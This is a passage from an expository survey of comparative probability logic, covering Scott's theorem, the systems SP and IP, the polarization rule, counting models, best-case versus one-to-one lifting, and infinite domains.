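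The theorem relies on a result of the mathematician Theodore Motzkin. If a system of this kind has no solution, then some of its inequalities, at least one of them strict, can be multiplied by positive whole numbers and added to give the contradiction 0 > 0. Whole numbers are enough because every unknown has the coefficient 1, 0 or −1 in each inequality.

Multiplying an inequality by 2 corresponds to listing its comparison twice. The unknowns cancel exactly when every state occurs equally often on both sides, which means that the two lists of events are balanced. Listing the comparisons from a proof of inconsistency, with a strict one last, therefore gives a violation of finite cancellation. If a ranking never violates finite cancellation, there is no such proof, so the system has a solution. Dividing the solution's values by their sum gives the probabilities. In the five-state example, the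 proof of inconsistency uses each of the four comparisons once.

The method also applies to an incomplete list of comparisons, since fewer comparisons mean fewer inequalities. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) examines which axioms guarantee a measure for a relation that compares only single states with sets of states.

### The system SP

To turn Scott's conditions into a logic, we must express balance in the language of ≿. For two equally long lists of sentences, we use the sentence "exactly as many sentences on the first list are true as on the second". Because the lists are finite, we can write this with "and", "or" and "not", by listing every way for both lists to have no true sentences, one true sentence each, and so on. Under a probability measure, this sentence is at least as likely as ⊤ exactly when the lists are balanced, apart from states with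 probability zero.

Harrison-Trainor and colleagues call the resulting system SP, for "sharp probability". It shares the two rules of IL, modus ponens and necessitation, and the axioms I1 and I2 in their printed form, which cause no difficulty here because being at least as likely as ⊤ now does mean being certain. The remaining axioms are these:

| Label | Axiom |
|---|---|
| A0, comparability | φ ≿ ψ or ψ ≿ φ |
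| A1 | φ ≿ ⊥ |
| A2, reflexivity | φ ≿ φ |
| A3 | not (⊥ ≿ ⊤) |
| A4, finite cancellation | if φ₁ ≿ ψ₁, ..., φₙ ≿ ψₙ, and it is certain that exactly as many of φ₁, ..., φₙ, φ′ are true as of ψ₁, ..., ψₙ, ψ′, then ψ′ ≿ φ′ |

A4 implies transitivity and quasi-additivity, so they need no separate axioms. With n = 0, A4 also ensures that logically equivalent sentences are equally likely. A0 restricts the system to single measures, since it fails for a set of measures when one gives φ the higher probability and another gives it to ψ.

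Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that a logic of this kind is sound and complete for probability measures, and Peter Gärdenfors gave a simpler version for finite sets of states in 1975. The completeness proof starts like the one for IL, by extending a sentence that the system cannot refute to a description that settles every comparison. The axioms ensure that these comparisons form a ranking that satisfies Scott's conditions. By Scott's theorem, some probability measure agrees with this ranking, and the original sentence is true under that measure.

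A4 is unattractive as an account of how people reason. Segerberg himself called it "formidable", according to Delgrande and colleagues, who add that it is opaque and that its length grows exponentially. For lists of four sentences, such as those that expose the five-state ranking, the sentence expressing balance already has 70 alternatives joined by "or". There are also infinitely many such axioms.

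### Why no finite list of axioms is enough

Ibeling and colleagues prove that no choice of axioms avoids the infinite list if the rules of inference are the ordinary ones.

An axiom scheme is a pattern such as "if φ ≿ ψ and ψ ≿ χ, then φ ≿ χ", in which each letter can stand for any sentence. Suppose every scheme on a finite list is valid for probabilities and has at most k letters. The events mentioned in an instance of a scheme divide the states into at most 2ᵏ cells, where states in the same cell belong to the same events. Merging each cell into a single state does not change whether the instance is true, so the instance must be true if the merged ranking has an agreeing measure. A ranking without an agreeing measure could therefore satisfy every scheme on the list, if every way of merging its states into 2ᵏ or fewer cells produced a ranking that has one.

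The five-state ranking is an example for k = 2. Two events divide the states into at most four cells, and every tie-free ranking on four cells that obeys de Finetti's axioms agrees with some probability measure. The five-state ranking therefore satisfies every valid principle about two events, even though no probability measure agrees with it.

For larger k, Ibeling and colleagues use a construction that the mathematician Peter Fishburn published in 1997. For every m ≥ 6, Fishburn found a ranking over m states that obeys de Finetti's axioms but violates finite cancellation, and every violation uses at least m − 1 different comparisons. If its states are merged into m − 3 cells or fewer, any violation in the merged ranking would also need at least m − 1 different comparisons, because it would be a violation in the original ranking too. But by a result of Kraft, Pratt, Seidenberg and Fishburn,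 a ranking over n states that lacks a measure always has a violation with at most n + 1 different comparisons, which here is at most m − 2. The merged ranking must therefore have a measure.

If the schemes in a list have at most k letters, the ranking with m at least 2ᵏ + 3 therefore satisfies the whole list but violates a cancellation axiom. Modus ponens and necessitation, applied to sentences that hold throughout a model, yield only sentences that also hold throughout it, so the list cannot prove that axiom.

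If the number of states is fixed at n, however, finitely many cancellation conditions suffice, and mathematicians have tried to find out how many comparisons these conditions must involve. At most n + 1 are needed, and Fishburn's construction shows that fewer than n − 1 are not always enough. He conjectured that n − 1 always suffice. Conder and Slinko refuted this with rankings over seven states in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, reports that Conder then showed that at least n are necessary for every n from 7 to 13, which leaves only n and n + 1 as possibilities.

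### Splitting events in half

The infinite list becomes unnecessary if we allow a stronger rule of inference. The logician John Burgess introduced the polarization rule in 2010, following an idea in the 1959 paper. Let h be a simple sentence that occurs in neither α nor φ. The rule says:

From "if (α and h) ≈ (α and not-h), then φ", infer φ.

If we can prove φ on the assumption that some new sentence h divides α into two equally likely halves, then we can prove φ outright. To see that this rule is sound, suppose that φ is false at some state of some probability model. We can replace every state where α is true with two copies, each with half the probability, and make h true at one copy and false at the other. Since h does not occur in φ, φ is still false, but now h divides α equally. So the premise of the rule is not valid either.

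The rule and de Finetti's axioms are enough to exclude the five-state ranking. A fair coin can split each of the five states into a heads half and a tails half, so that state 1 becomes 1h and 1t. Formally, this takes one use of the rule for each state. If A ≺ B, then the heads half of A is less likely than the heads half of B, and likewise for tails. Otherwise each half of A would be at least as likely as the corresponding half of B, and adding the halves would give A ≿ B.

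Take the heads half of {4} ≺ {1, 3} and the tails half of {2, 3} ≺ {1, 4}. The events on each side no longer overlap, so we can add the comparisons:

{4h, 2t, 3t} ≺ {1h, 3h, 1t, 4t}.

Since 4h is as likely as 4t, and 3t is as likely as 3h, these cancel, leaving {2t} ≺ {1h, 1t}. Half of state 2 is therefore less likely than the whole of state 1. This is the inequality p₂ < 2p₁, which we could not express using the original events. Treating the other two comparisons in the same way gives {1h, 1t} ≺ {2t}, a contradiction.

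The argument against finite lists does not apply to this rule, because polarization does not preserve truth within a single ranking. The five-state ranking has no ties, so only its impossible event divides into equal halves. For any other α, "if α divides equally, then φ" is therefore true of the ranking even if φ is false, because the condition is never met. The rule is safe only because we use it to derive valid sentences from other valid sentences, and we can add states to a probability model whenever we need them.

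Ibeling and colleagues prove directly that quasi-additivity and polarization, together with comparability, transitivity and a few elementary principles, form a complete system. Earlier proofs derived the cancellation axioms from polarization and then relied on Scott's theorem. The direct proof follows the school method of solving inequalities by removing one unknown at a time. To remove x, add each inequality that bounds x from below to each one that bounds it from above, so that x cancels. If the system is inconsistent, this process ends in 0 > 0. In a language without a plus sign, "or" can express addition only when events do not overlap, so the proof needs enough copies of each state. Splitting every state r times provides 2ʳ copies. With an explicit plus sign in the language, the proof would need no copies and the list of axioms would be finite.

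Hardy proves a similar result for the rankings themselves in *Scaled Boolean Algebras*. He calls a ranking divided if, whenever one event is more likely than another, some part of the first is exactly as likely as the second. A finite ranking in which only the impossible event is null has an agreeing measure exactly when splitting its states can make it divided.

De Finetti knew that extra events could rescue his conjecture, but he did not use them. Snow suggests that the conjecture appealed to him because it needed no gambling apparatus, since he regarded probability as wholly subjective and distrusted objective notions of chance. This objection to extra events has force if the axioms are supposed to describe a person's comparisons, because the person may never have compared anything with a coin. It has less force against polarization as a rule of proof, which uses the coin only in intermediate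 steps and does not require the person to have beliefs about it.

### Counting states

Van der Hoek proved that SP is also sound and complete for finite models in which φ ≿ ψ means that φ is true in at least as many states as ψ.

Counting states amounts to giving every state the same probability, so whatever is valid for probability measures is valid for counting. For the converse, we must show that any sentence true in some probability model is also true in some counting model. Such a sentence distinguishes only finitely many events, and the comparisons between them form a finite system of linear inequalities. The coefficients are whole numbers, so if the system has a solution, it also has a rational one. We put these fractions over a common denominator and replace each state with as many copies as its numerator. Comparing events by counting copies then gives the same results as comparing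 them by probability.

For example, if horse a wins a two-horse race with probability 1/√2, no finite number of equally likely states can reproduce that number. But the comparisons only require that a is more likely to win than b and that a win for b is not impossible. A model with two states where a wins and one where b wins satisfies both. Maclagan's weights of 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22 likewise become a model with 75 equally likely states.

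States with probability 0, such as those in which a scratched horse wins, should be possible but not counted. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues therefore state the theorem for models with a designated subset of states and count only the states in that subset.

Counting is closer to best-case lifting than addition seems to be. One finite set has at least as many members as another exactly when each member of the second can be matched with a different member of the first. Best-case lifting also matches states, but one state in the first set can be matched with many in the second.

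## Why unlikely cases add up in one system and not in the other

Best-case lifting obeys the union principle: if A ≿ B and A ≿ C, then A ≿ (B or C). Probabilities instead obey quasi-additivity: A ≿ B exactly when (A without B) ≿ (B without A). Combining both principles in one logic would leave almost nothing to compare.

### How the two principles clash

Suppose a relation obeys both principles, A and B share no states, and A ≿ B. By reflexivity A ≿ A, so the union principle gives A ≿ (A or B). Quasi-additivity then lets us remove the states that the two sides share, which are all the states in A. This leaves ∅ ≿ B, which means that B is null.

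The same restriction applies to events that overlap. If A ≿ B, then quasi-additivity gives (A without B) ≿ (B without A). These events share no states, so "B without A" is null. A is therefore at least as likely as B only if B cannot happen without A, apart from null cases. Someone who accepted both principles could say that a South American team is at least as likely to win the World Cup as Brazil is, but they could not rank Brazil against Germany without treating a win by one of them as null.

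If comparability also holds, then of any two states, one ranks at least as high as the other, and the argument makes the other null. So at most one state is not null. If there are finitely many states, exactly one is not null, because the union principle makes any collection of null states null, and the certain event is not null. Every event is then as likely as the certain event if it includes that state, and null otherwise.

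In the three-horse race with b and c level, best-case lifting ranks a above b and c, so adding quasi-additivity would rule out a win for either of them. The tie between b and c would be enough by itself, since b ≿ c makes c null and c ≿ b makes b null. The union principle fails for the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Because a is at least as likely as itself and as b, the principle requires a to be at least as likely as "a or b", but 0.4 is less than 0.7. It also fails for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, even though a is then likelier than b and c together, because "a or b" has probability 0.8. If a is the favourite, the principle holds only for the probabilities 1, 0 and 0.

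Keeping only a rule for "more likely than", to avoid the derivation's comparison of A with an event that already contains A, is also very restrictive when combined with quasi-additivity. Halpern's qualitative property is such a rule: if (A or B) ≻ C and (A or C) ≻ B, then A ≻ (B or C). *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 1998) shows that under both conditions no state can rank below two equally likely states unless it is null. Suppose a and b are joint favourites and c is an outsider that could still win. Then "a or b" is more likely than c, and by quasi-additivity "a or c" is more likely than b, since a alone is already as likely as b. The qualitative property then makes a more likely than "b or c", which is a contradiction because a is only as likely as b. By a theorem in *A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations*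 (2012), the two conditions together allow little except probabilities so unequal that each state outweighs all the lower ones together, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Taking the maximum or the sum

If there are finitely many states and the ordering ranks them all, we can give each state a weight. Under best-case lifting, the weight of an event is the largest weight among its states, while under probability it is the sum of their weights.

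The larger of x and x is x, so combining a weight with an equal one changes nothing. This is why the union principle holds for the maximum. Addition, by contrast, lets us cancel a common term, since x + z = y + z implies x = y. If an operation ⊕ had both properties, every weight would be zero. We would have x ⊕ x = x = x ⊕ 0, and cancelling x on both sides gives x = 0.

Cancelling fails for the maximum because a large shared weight can be the maximum on both sides, whatever the smaller weights are. Holliday and Icard motivate quasi-additivity with the judgment that either Brazil or Qatar is at least as likely to win the World Cup as either the United States or Qatar. This seems to be a roundabout way of saying that Brazil is at least as likely to win as the United States. But if Qatar is the favourite, best-case lifting makes the first comparison true however poor Brazil's chances are, because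 Qatar is the best case on both sides.

Addition lets small probabilities accumulate. Suppose that in a race of nineteen horses, the favourite has probability 0.1 of winning and the others have 0.05 each. The favourite is twice as likely to win as any rival, but it will lose with probability 0.9. Under best-case lifting, by contrast, the eighteen rivals together are no more likely to win than one of them alone.

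Raising each weight to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root of the total gives a gradual transition from the sum to the maximum. With p = 1 this is ordinary addition, and as p grows the result approaches the largest weight. With p = 3, the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 contribute 0.064, 0.027 and 0.027, so a now outweighs b and c together. But for every finite p this is still addition with different weights, so quasi-additivity holds and "a or b" still outweighs a. The union principle becomes valid only in the limit, where quasi-additivity fails.

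### Numbers on both sides

The use of numbers does not distinguish the two logics. Possibility measures are numerical but obey the union principle, and counting states gives the logic of probability without assigning any probabilities.

Counting still produces whole numbers, but Ibeling and colleagues show that even these are unnecessary. They interpret the probability of an event as a string that repeats a single symbol, like strokes in a tally. To combine two events that do not overlap, we put their strings end to end. One event is at least as likely as another if its string contains the other's. In the race, a could have four strokes and b and c three each, so "b or c" has six. The principles valid under this interpretation are exactly those valid for probabilities.

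More generally, Ibeling and colleagues allow any totally ordered collection of magnitudes with an operation for joining them, provided the operation behaves like addition in a few basic respects and meets two cancellation conditions. One condition is that if x joined with z is at least as great as y joined with w, and z is no greater than w, then x is at least as great as y. The maximum violates this when x is 0, y is 0.5, and z and w are both 1, because both sides then equal 1 even though x is less than y.

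### Finite and infinite sets

A single definition of size yields both logics: a set S is at least as large as a set T if we can pair each member of T with a different member of S. Georg Cantor extended this test from finite sets to infinite ones. For finite sets, quasi-additivity holds as before.

For infinite sets, quasi-additivity fails but the union principle holds. We can pair each whole number n with the even number 2n, so there are at least as many even numbers as whole numbers. If we remove the even numbers from both sets, the first is empty and the second still contains all the odd numbers, so quasi-additivity fails. The union principle holds because the even and odd numbers are equally numerous, and together they are no more numerous than either set alone. *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (Harrison-Trainor and Kulshreshtha, 2022) explains that, under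 the standard axioms of set theory, the size of a union is the larger of the two sets' sizes whenever at least one of them is infinite.

We can build both versions of the horse race this way. If a, b and c are sets with four, three and three members, their sizes reproduce the probabilistic ranking. In the other version, a contains all the points on a line, and b and c are two separate endless lists, such as the even and the odd numbers. Cantor proved that no list can include every point on a line, so a is larger than b and c together. Every event that includes a is as large as a, and these events form the top level of best-case lifting. The event "b or c" is as large as b, so it belongs with b and c on the middle level, and the empty set is at the bottom.

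*The Logic of Comparative Cardinality* (Ding, Harrison-Trainor and Holliday, 2020) gives a complete system of axioms for comparing sets that may be finite or infinite. Collecting the laws that both kinds of set obey is not enough, as a ranking in Ding's (2018) talk of the same title shows. Suppose a is larger than b, b is larger than c, and any two of them together are as large as all three. This ranking is total and transitive, and no set is smaller than any of its parts. But "a or b" is larger than a, which would be impossible if a were infinite, because b is smaller than a. So a is finite, and so are the smaller sets b and c. Quasi-additivity then requires "a or c" to be larger than "b or c", but the ranking makes them equal, so no sets have these sizes.

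The combined system therefore has to apply quasi-additivity to finite sets and the union principle to infinite ones, and to rank every infinite set above every finite one. The language has no word for "finite", but comparisons of size usually determine which sets are finite. If adding a set no larger than S makes S larger, S is finite. If adding something from outside S leaves its size the same, S is infinite. Ding found one kind of exception, in which there is a single smallest non-empty set and every other non-empty set is infinite and larger than it. That smallest set could have one member or infinitely many without changing any comparison. This may be because the two principles conflict only when there are at least two finite pieces to compare.

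### Comparability is a separate matter

Whether any two events are comparable is independent of whether weights add. Both kinds of model can satisfy comparability, and both can lose it.

Suppose again that b prefers dry ground and c prefers wet, and that nobody knows whether the ground will be dry or wet. One measure, for dry ground, gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and another, for wet ground, gives them 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. If A ≿ B means that A is at least as probable as B on both measures, then b and c are unranked, but a is at least as likely as each of them. Quasi-additivity holds because it holds for each measure separately. The union principle still fails because "b or c" has probability 0.6 on both measures, while a has only 0.4.

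Best-case lifting can lose comparability in the same way. If a comparison must hold under two total orderings, one with a above b above c and the other with a above c above b, the result is the same as for a single ordering that puts a on top and leaves b and c unranked relative to each other. The groups of states in the completeness proof for IL work like this too. Each group is in effect a separate possibility measure, and a comparison holds overall only if it holds in every group.

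Set theory also separates the two issues. The axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once, is equivalent to the claim that any two sets are comparable in size. Harrison-Trainor and Kulshreshtha work without this axiom. A set is Dedekind-finite if it is larger than each of its proper subsets. Without the axiom, such a set may be infinite in the ordinary sense, and two such sets may be incomparable. They still obey cancellation, and their logic is exactly that of sets of measures. Dropping the axiom has a greater effect on sets that are not Dedekind-finite. Every principle valid for all of them is then valid for finite sets too, so the union principle, which fails for finite sets, is no longer valid for them. Best-case lifting does not depend on comparability in this way, since the union principle holds for partial orderings too.

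Philosophers disagree about whether likelihood should satisfy comparability. Holliday and Icard mention Koopman and the economist John Maynard Keynes among the doubters. Most people would conclude from "snow is not at least as likely as rain" that rain is more likely than snow, but this does not follow without comparability, because the two might be unranked. Defenders of incomparability can reply that someone with no evidence about either should not accept the premise in its ordinary sense, since it suggests that snow is less likely.

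The table shows which principles are valid in each kind of model. A "total" ordering ranks all states, while a "partial" one may leave some unranked. Possibility measures belong in the first column of models, and counting finitely many states belongs in the third. The last column covers every ranking that satisfies de Finetti's axioms, even if no measure agrees with it.

| Principle | Best case, total ordering | Best case, partial ordering | One measure | Set of measures | De Finetti's axioms |
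|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Union principle | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Quasi-additivity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite cancellation | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Comparability | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| If A ≿ not-A, then A ≿ B | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| If "B without A" is not null, then (A or B) ≻ A | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
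| If B ≿ A, and A is more likely than not, then so is B | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Allowing partial orderings or several measures changes only the comparability row for these principles. One-to-one lifting, which requires each B-state to have its own A-state, does not guarantee comparability even when the ordering ranks every state.

Harrison-Trainor and colleagues point out that removing comparability from the system SP leaves a system that is sound but not complete for sets of measures. Suppose two balanced lists contain E twice on one side and F twice on the other, and each remaining event on E's side is at least as likely as its partner. Every measure must then make F at least as probable as E. With comparability, finite cancellation can prove this. Either F ≿ E holds, or E ≿ F holds and can be used as a further premise to derive F ≿ E. Without comparability, the proof can't assume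 that one of these cases holds, so the system needs a stronger cancellation axiom that allows such repetitions.

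## A plausibility ordering that yields a probabilistic logic

Best-case lifting departs from probability because one A-state can match any number of B-states. Yalcin listed the patterns of English that it gets wrong and asked whether another way of lifting an ordering of states would do better. In reply, Holliday and Icard proposed a small change called one-to-one lifting, under which A ≿ B when we can pair each state in B with a distinct state in A that is at least as plausible.

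### One match for each state

In the three-horse race, with a ahead and b and c level, {a} ≿ {b, c} now fails, because a can match b or c but not both. {b, c} ≿ {a} fails too, because neither b nor c is as plausible as a. So the rule leaves these two events unranked, as it should if all we have is the ranking of single horses. It ranks every other pair:

| Level | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b, c} |
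| 2 | {a, b} and {a, c}, tied |
| 3 | {a} and {b, c}, unranked against each other |
| 4 | {b} and {c}, tied |
| 5 | no horse wins |

The relation holds in 37 of the 64 ordered pairs, compared with 45 under best-case lifting. The eight pairs that drop out include {b} ≿ {b, c} and {a} ≿ {a, b, c}, so the favourite is no longer ranked as likely as an event that is certain. The union principle fails because a is at least as likely as b and at least as likely as c, but not at least as likely as "b or c".

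With four states ranked a, b, c, d, the rule leaves 10 of the 120 pairs of events unranked, including {a, d} against {b, c}. Holliday and Icard do not see these gaps as a defect. An ordering of states, even a total one, does not contain enough information to rank all events.

### What the rule computes

A probability measure *respects* an ordering of states if it gives s at least as much probability as t whenever s ≽ t. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard prove in *Inferring Probability Comparisons* that, for finitely many states, A ≿ B holds under one-to-one lifting exactly when every measure that respects the ordering gives A at least as much probability as B.

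Half of the proof is easy. If each B-state can be matched with a different A-state that is at least as probable, then the A-states together are at least as probable as the B-states.

For the other half we need a measure that respects the ordering and gives B the higher value whenever the pairing is impossible. The paper's proof uses cancellation axioms, but a shorter one uses only Hall's marriage theorem, from 1935. Suppose each guest at a dance accepts only certain partners. Hall's theorem says that every guest can have a different acceptable partner unless some group of guests has fewer acceptable partners in total than members.

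Here the guests are the B-states, and each can be paired with any A-state at least as plausible as itself. If the pairing is impossible, some group C of B-states has fewer possible partners than members. Let U be the set of states at least as plausible as some member of C. The A-states in U are the possible partners of C, and U also contains C, so U has more B-states than A-states. Consider the measure that gives every state in U the same probability and every other state 0. It respects the ordering, because anything at least as plausible as a member of U is also in U. It gives B more probability than A, which completes the proof.

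In the race, the construction yields the two measures that make {a} and {b, c} incomparable. For {a} ≿ {b, c}, the group without enough partners is {b, c}, U contains all three horses, and each horse gets probability 1/3. For {b, c} ≿ {a}, the group is {a}, U contains only a, and a gets probability 1.

Harrison-Trainor and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a driver going to meet a friend at an airport. The driver doesn't know which airline the friend took, but thinks United more likely than Delta, Delta more likely than Southwest, and American more likely than Frontier. Suppose terminal A serves United and American, and terminal B serves the other three. Best-case lifting ranks terminal A higher, since United can be matched with both Delta and Southwest. But the chances might be 40% for United, 30% for Delta, 20% for Southwest, 7% for American and 3% for Frontier, which would make terminal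 B more likely, at 53% to 47%. One-to-one lifting leaves the two terminals unranked. If Southwest and Frontier used a terminal C instead, one-to-one lifting would rank A above both B and C, and the driver could choose A without estimating any probabilities.

The same rule applies outside probability. If we know only how single objects compare on a balance, it gives exactly the comparisons between groups of objects that follow from this.

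### The logic of sets of measures

By the theorem, a finite ordering under one-to-one lifting behaves like the set of all measures that respect it. Sets of measures are also motivated independently, in work on imprecise probability. Ding, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability*, quote Keynes on whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. A set of measures gives this result if some of its measures put the probability of rain above one half and others put it below.

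The logic of sets of measures is called IP. It has the same rules as SP, the logic of a single measure, and keeps the axioms A1 to A3, I1 and I2. It drops comparability (A0), and it replaces finite cancellation (A4) with a stronger axiom, A4′, in which the last pair of sentences may occur any number k of times:

Suppose φᵢ ≿ ψᵢ for each i from 1 to n. If it is certain that the list φ₁, ..., φₙ with k copies of φ′ added contains exactly as many true formulas as the list ψ₁, ..., ψₙ with k copies of ψ′ added, then ψ′ ≿ φ′.

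A six-state example shows why dropping comparability is not enough. Suppose {4, 5} ≿ {1, 2}, {5, 6} ≿ {2, 3} and {4, 6} ≿ {1, 3}. Each state occurs twice in the sum of the three inequalities, so twice the probability of {4, 5, 6} is at least twice that of {1, 2, 3}. Every measure that satisfies the premises therefore satisfies {4, 5, 6} ≿ {1, 2, 3}. A4′ gives this conclusion with k = 2.

A4 does not yield {4, 5, 6} ≿ {1, 2, 3} from the three premises unless we also assume comparability. Consider the relation that contains only the comparisons we can reach by adding up the premises, each as often as we like, with or without extra states on the left, and cancelling whatever occurs on both sides. This relation satisfies A4, because a sum of such sums is another one. But it does not contain {4, 5, 6} ≿ {1, 2, 3}. Both sides have three states, so we cannot have added extra ones on the left. And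 each premise trades two states for two, so no whole number of premises adds up to a trade of three for three. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues gave the first proof that A4′ is stronger than A4, in *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability*; earlier writers had suggested this without proving it.

The repetitions come from the method behind Scott's theorem. Suppose a relation does not contain A ≿ B. To represent it by a set of measures, we need some measure that satisfies every comparison in the relation and also makes B strictly more probable than A. If no such measure exists, then by Motzkin's result we can multiply these inequalities by whole numbers and add them to get 0 > 0. Let k be the multiplier of the strict inequality. The resulting lists, with B and A repeated k times, are balanced, so A4′ implies that A ≿ B is in the relation, which contradicts our assumption. The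 set consists of one such measure for every missing comparison. Ríos Insua proved this representation theorem in 1992, and Alon and Heifetz used a version of it in 2014 to show that IP is sound and complete for sets of measures.

Icard has offered a reason for a person to obey these axioms. Suppose that someone who thinks A more likely than B will pay a little to have a prize depend on A rather than B. That person can be led to choose an option that is worse than another, however the world turns out, exactly when no set of measures fits their comparisons. Like Snow's argument for finite cancellation, this argument applies only to people who treat separate bets as adding up.

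### From measures back to orderings

In 2013 Holliday and Icard stated that the ordinary cancellation axioms, without comparability, are sound for one-to-one lifting, but left open whether they are complete. They are not complete, because A4′ is also valid under one-to-one lifting and does not follow from them. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues proved in 2017 that IP, which includes A4′, is sound and complete for finite orderings under one-to-one lifting. Soundness follows immediately because each finite ordering gives the same comparisons as the set of measures that respect it.

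For completeness we have to turn any finite set of measures into an ordering that makes the same sentences true. As in van der Hoek's counting models, the idea is to copy states in proportion to their probabilities. Take the earlier race with one measure for dry ground and one for wet. We make a group of 20 states for each measure, so that a's probability of 0.4, for example, becomes 8 states:

| Group | a wins | b wins | c wins |
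|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| wet | 8 | 5 | 7 |

All states in a group are equally plausible, and states in different groups are unranked against each other. A state can therefore match only states in its own group, so A ≿ B holds exactly when A has at least as many states as B in both groups, or equivalently, when A is at least as probable as B on both measures. The events b and c remain unranked because c has fewer dry states than b, and b has fewer wet states than c.

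The logic stays the same even if the ordering has to rank every pair of states. Suppose we put all the dry states above all the wet ones. Spare dry states could now match wet ones, which might create comparisons that the measures do not support. We prevent this by replacing each wet state with 21 copies. Any shortage of wet states is now at least 21, so the 20 dry states cannot make it up. For example, b ≿ c still fails, because b has 105 wet states and c has 147.

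### What a fixed set of states cannot express

One-to-one lifting matches sets of measures, so it does not validate everything that holds for a single measure. The only missing principle is comparability, and adding it to IP gives SP.

A second limit is that when the states are given, one-to-one lifting may be unable to produce an ordinary probability ranking. This is easy to miss because the completeness theorem lets us choose the states. Suppose a, b and c have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that "a wins" is exactly as likely as "b or c wins". Harrison-Trainor and colleagues prove that under one-to-one lifting two events can tie only if we can pair each state in one with an equally plausible state in the other, with none left over. An event with one state can therefore never tie with an event that has two. To get the tie we need more states, for example ten equally plausible ones, with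 a winning in five, b in three and c in two.

The same happens with sets of measures. Ding and colleagues discuss the puzzle of three prisoners, a, b and c, one of whom will live. Each has a one-third chance of living, and the jailer will tell a the name of another prisoner who will die. If a is the one to live, the jailer can name either b or c, and a may have no opinion about how the jailer would choose. This gives four states, two of them with a alive, and a set of measures on which "a lives" is exactly as likely as "b lives". No ordering of the four states gives this result, because the first event has two states and the second has one. Six states are enough, in two groups of three equally plausible states. In one group the jailer, given the choice, would certainly name b, and in the other the jailer would certainly name c.

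It is questionable how qualitative these models still are. In the models that the completeness proof builds, the ordering only separates the groups, and the number of copies encodes the probabilities. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is about what follows from the sentences. But it weakens the suggestion that the kind of bare ranking of possibilities a person might actually have can replace numbers. A ranking of the three horses gives only the comparisons shared by all measures that respect it, so it doesn't capture the opinion that horse a is exactly as likely to win as to lose.

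### Infinitely many states

The theorem covers finite orderings. Holliday and Icard extend their claims to infinite orderings that contain no infinite sequence of different states in which each is at least as plausible as the one before. Logicians call such orderings Noetherian.

Removing shared states from a comparison shows what the condition is for. Suppose A ≿ B, and we start from a state in B but not in A. Its partner is in A. If the partner is also in B, it has a partner of its own, and we move on to that one. No two states share a partner, so we never return to a state already visited. If there are finitely many states, the path must end at a state in A but not in B. Pairing the start of each path with its end shows that (A without B) ≿ (B without A). With infinitely many states, the path may never end, and then quasi-additivity can fail.

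Marushak's 2020 paper *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* turned this into an objection. Suppose we know that the number of stars is finite but have no upper bound, and every number seems equally plausible. Pairing each number n with 2n makes "the number is even" at least as likely as "the number is even or odd", since the path from 1 goes through 2, 4, 8 and so on, which are all even. "Even or odd" is certain, so "even" should be probable. But pairing n with n + 1 makes "odd" at least as likely as "even", so "even" is not more likely than not. The pattern "if ψ ≿ φ, and probably φ, then probably ψ" therefore fails, and it was one of the patterns that counted against best-case lifting.

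The Noetherian condition excludes this example, but Marushak argues that the condition has no good justification. Holliday and Icard compare it with the fact that no infinite sequence of states can have positive probabilities that never decrease. Marushak replies that a finitely additive measure can give every single number probability 0 and still give "even" probability one half, so probability does allow all numbers to be equally likely. The condition also fits badly with Kratzer's account, in which standards of normality supplied by the context determine the ordering of worlds. If the context supplies none, all worlds tie, which the condition forbids when there are infinitely many worlds.

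Marushak's alternative has a problem too. If every exact number of stars has probability 0, then "there are a googol stars" is no more likely than a contradiction, which Marushak calls absurd. The proposed repair keeps the comparison of probabilities but adds that φ ≿ ψ holds only if φ is possible whenever ψ is, and necessary whenever ψ is. But now "there are a hundred billion stars" is at least as likely as "there are ten billion or a hundred billion", since both have probability 0, both are possible and neither is necessary. If we remove the shared state from both sides, we get that a contradiction is at least as likely as "there are ten billion stars", which the repair makes false. So quasi-additivity fails here as well. Marushak accepts the first comparison because both sentences are false in equally many worlds. That is unlikely to satisfy someone who found quasi-additivity compelling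 in the finite case.

Marushak left open whether another lifting could avoid the condition. Ding (2021), in *Regularity and Relative Likelihood*, a talk on joint work with Holliday and Icard, presents several. Under the one Ding prefers, A ≿ B holds when only finitely many states are in B but not in A, and each of them has its own partner, at least as plausible, among the states in A but not in B. For finite orderings this is the same as one-to-one lifting, and for infinite ones it satisfies all the axioms of IP without any further condition. In the example of the stars, any two exact numbers are equally likely, and "even" is no longer at least as likely as "even or odd", because there are infinitely many odd numbers to match.

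This lifting does not rank "even" against "odd", although many people would call them equally likely. Ding defends this as a way to stay as agnostic about infinity as possible. The corresponding measures also need infinitesimal values, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Another lifting corresponds to measures with ordinary values, but it makes every exact number of stars a null event. Ding's talk leaves open which logic the original one-to-one lifting yields when infinite orderings are unrestricted.

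One could also defend the Noetherian condition by denying that it makes sense to regard infinitely many possibilities as equally likely. Some philosophers reject fair lotteries with an endless list of tickets because they violate countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of events. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (DiBella, 2022) shows that the qualitative version of this argument would also rule out uniform distributions over a continuous range, such as a random point on a line, which is a serious drawback of this defense.

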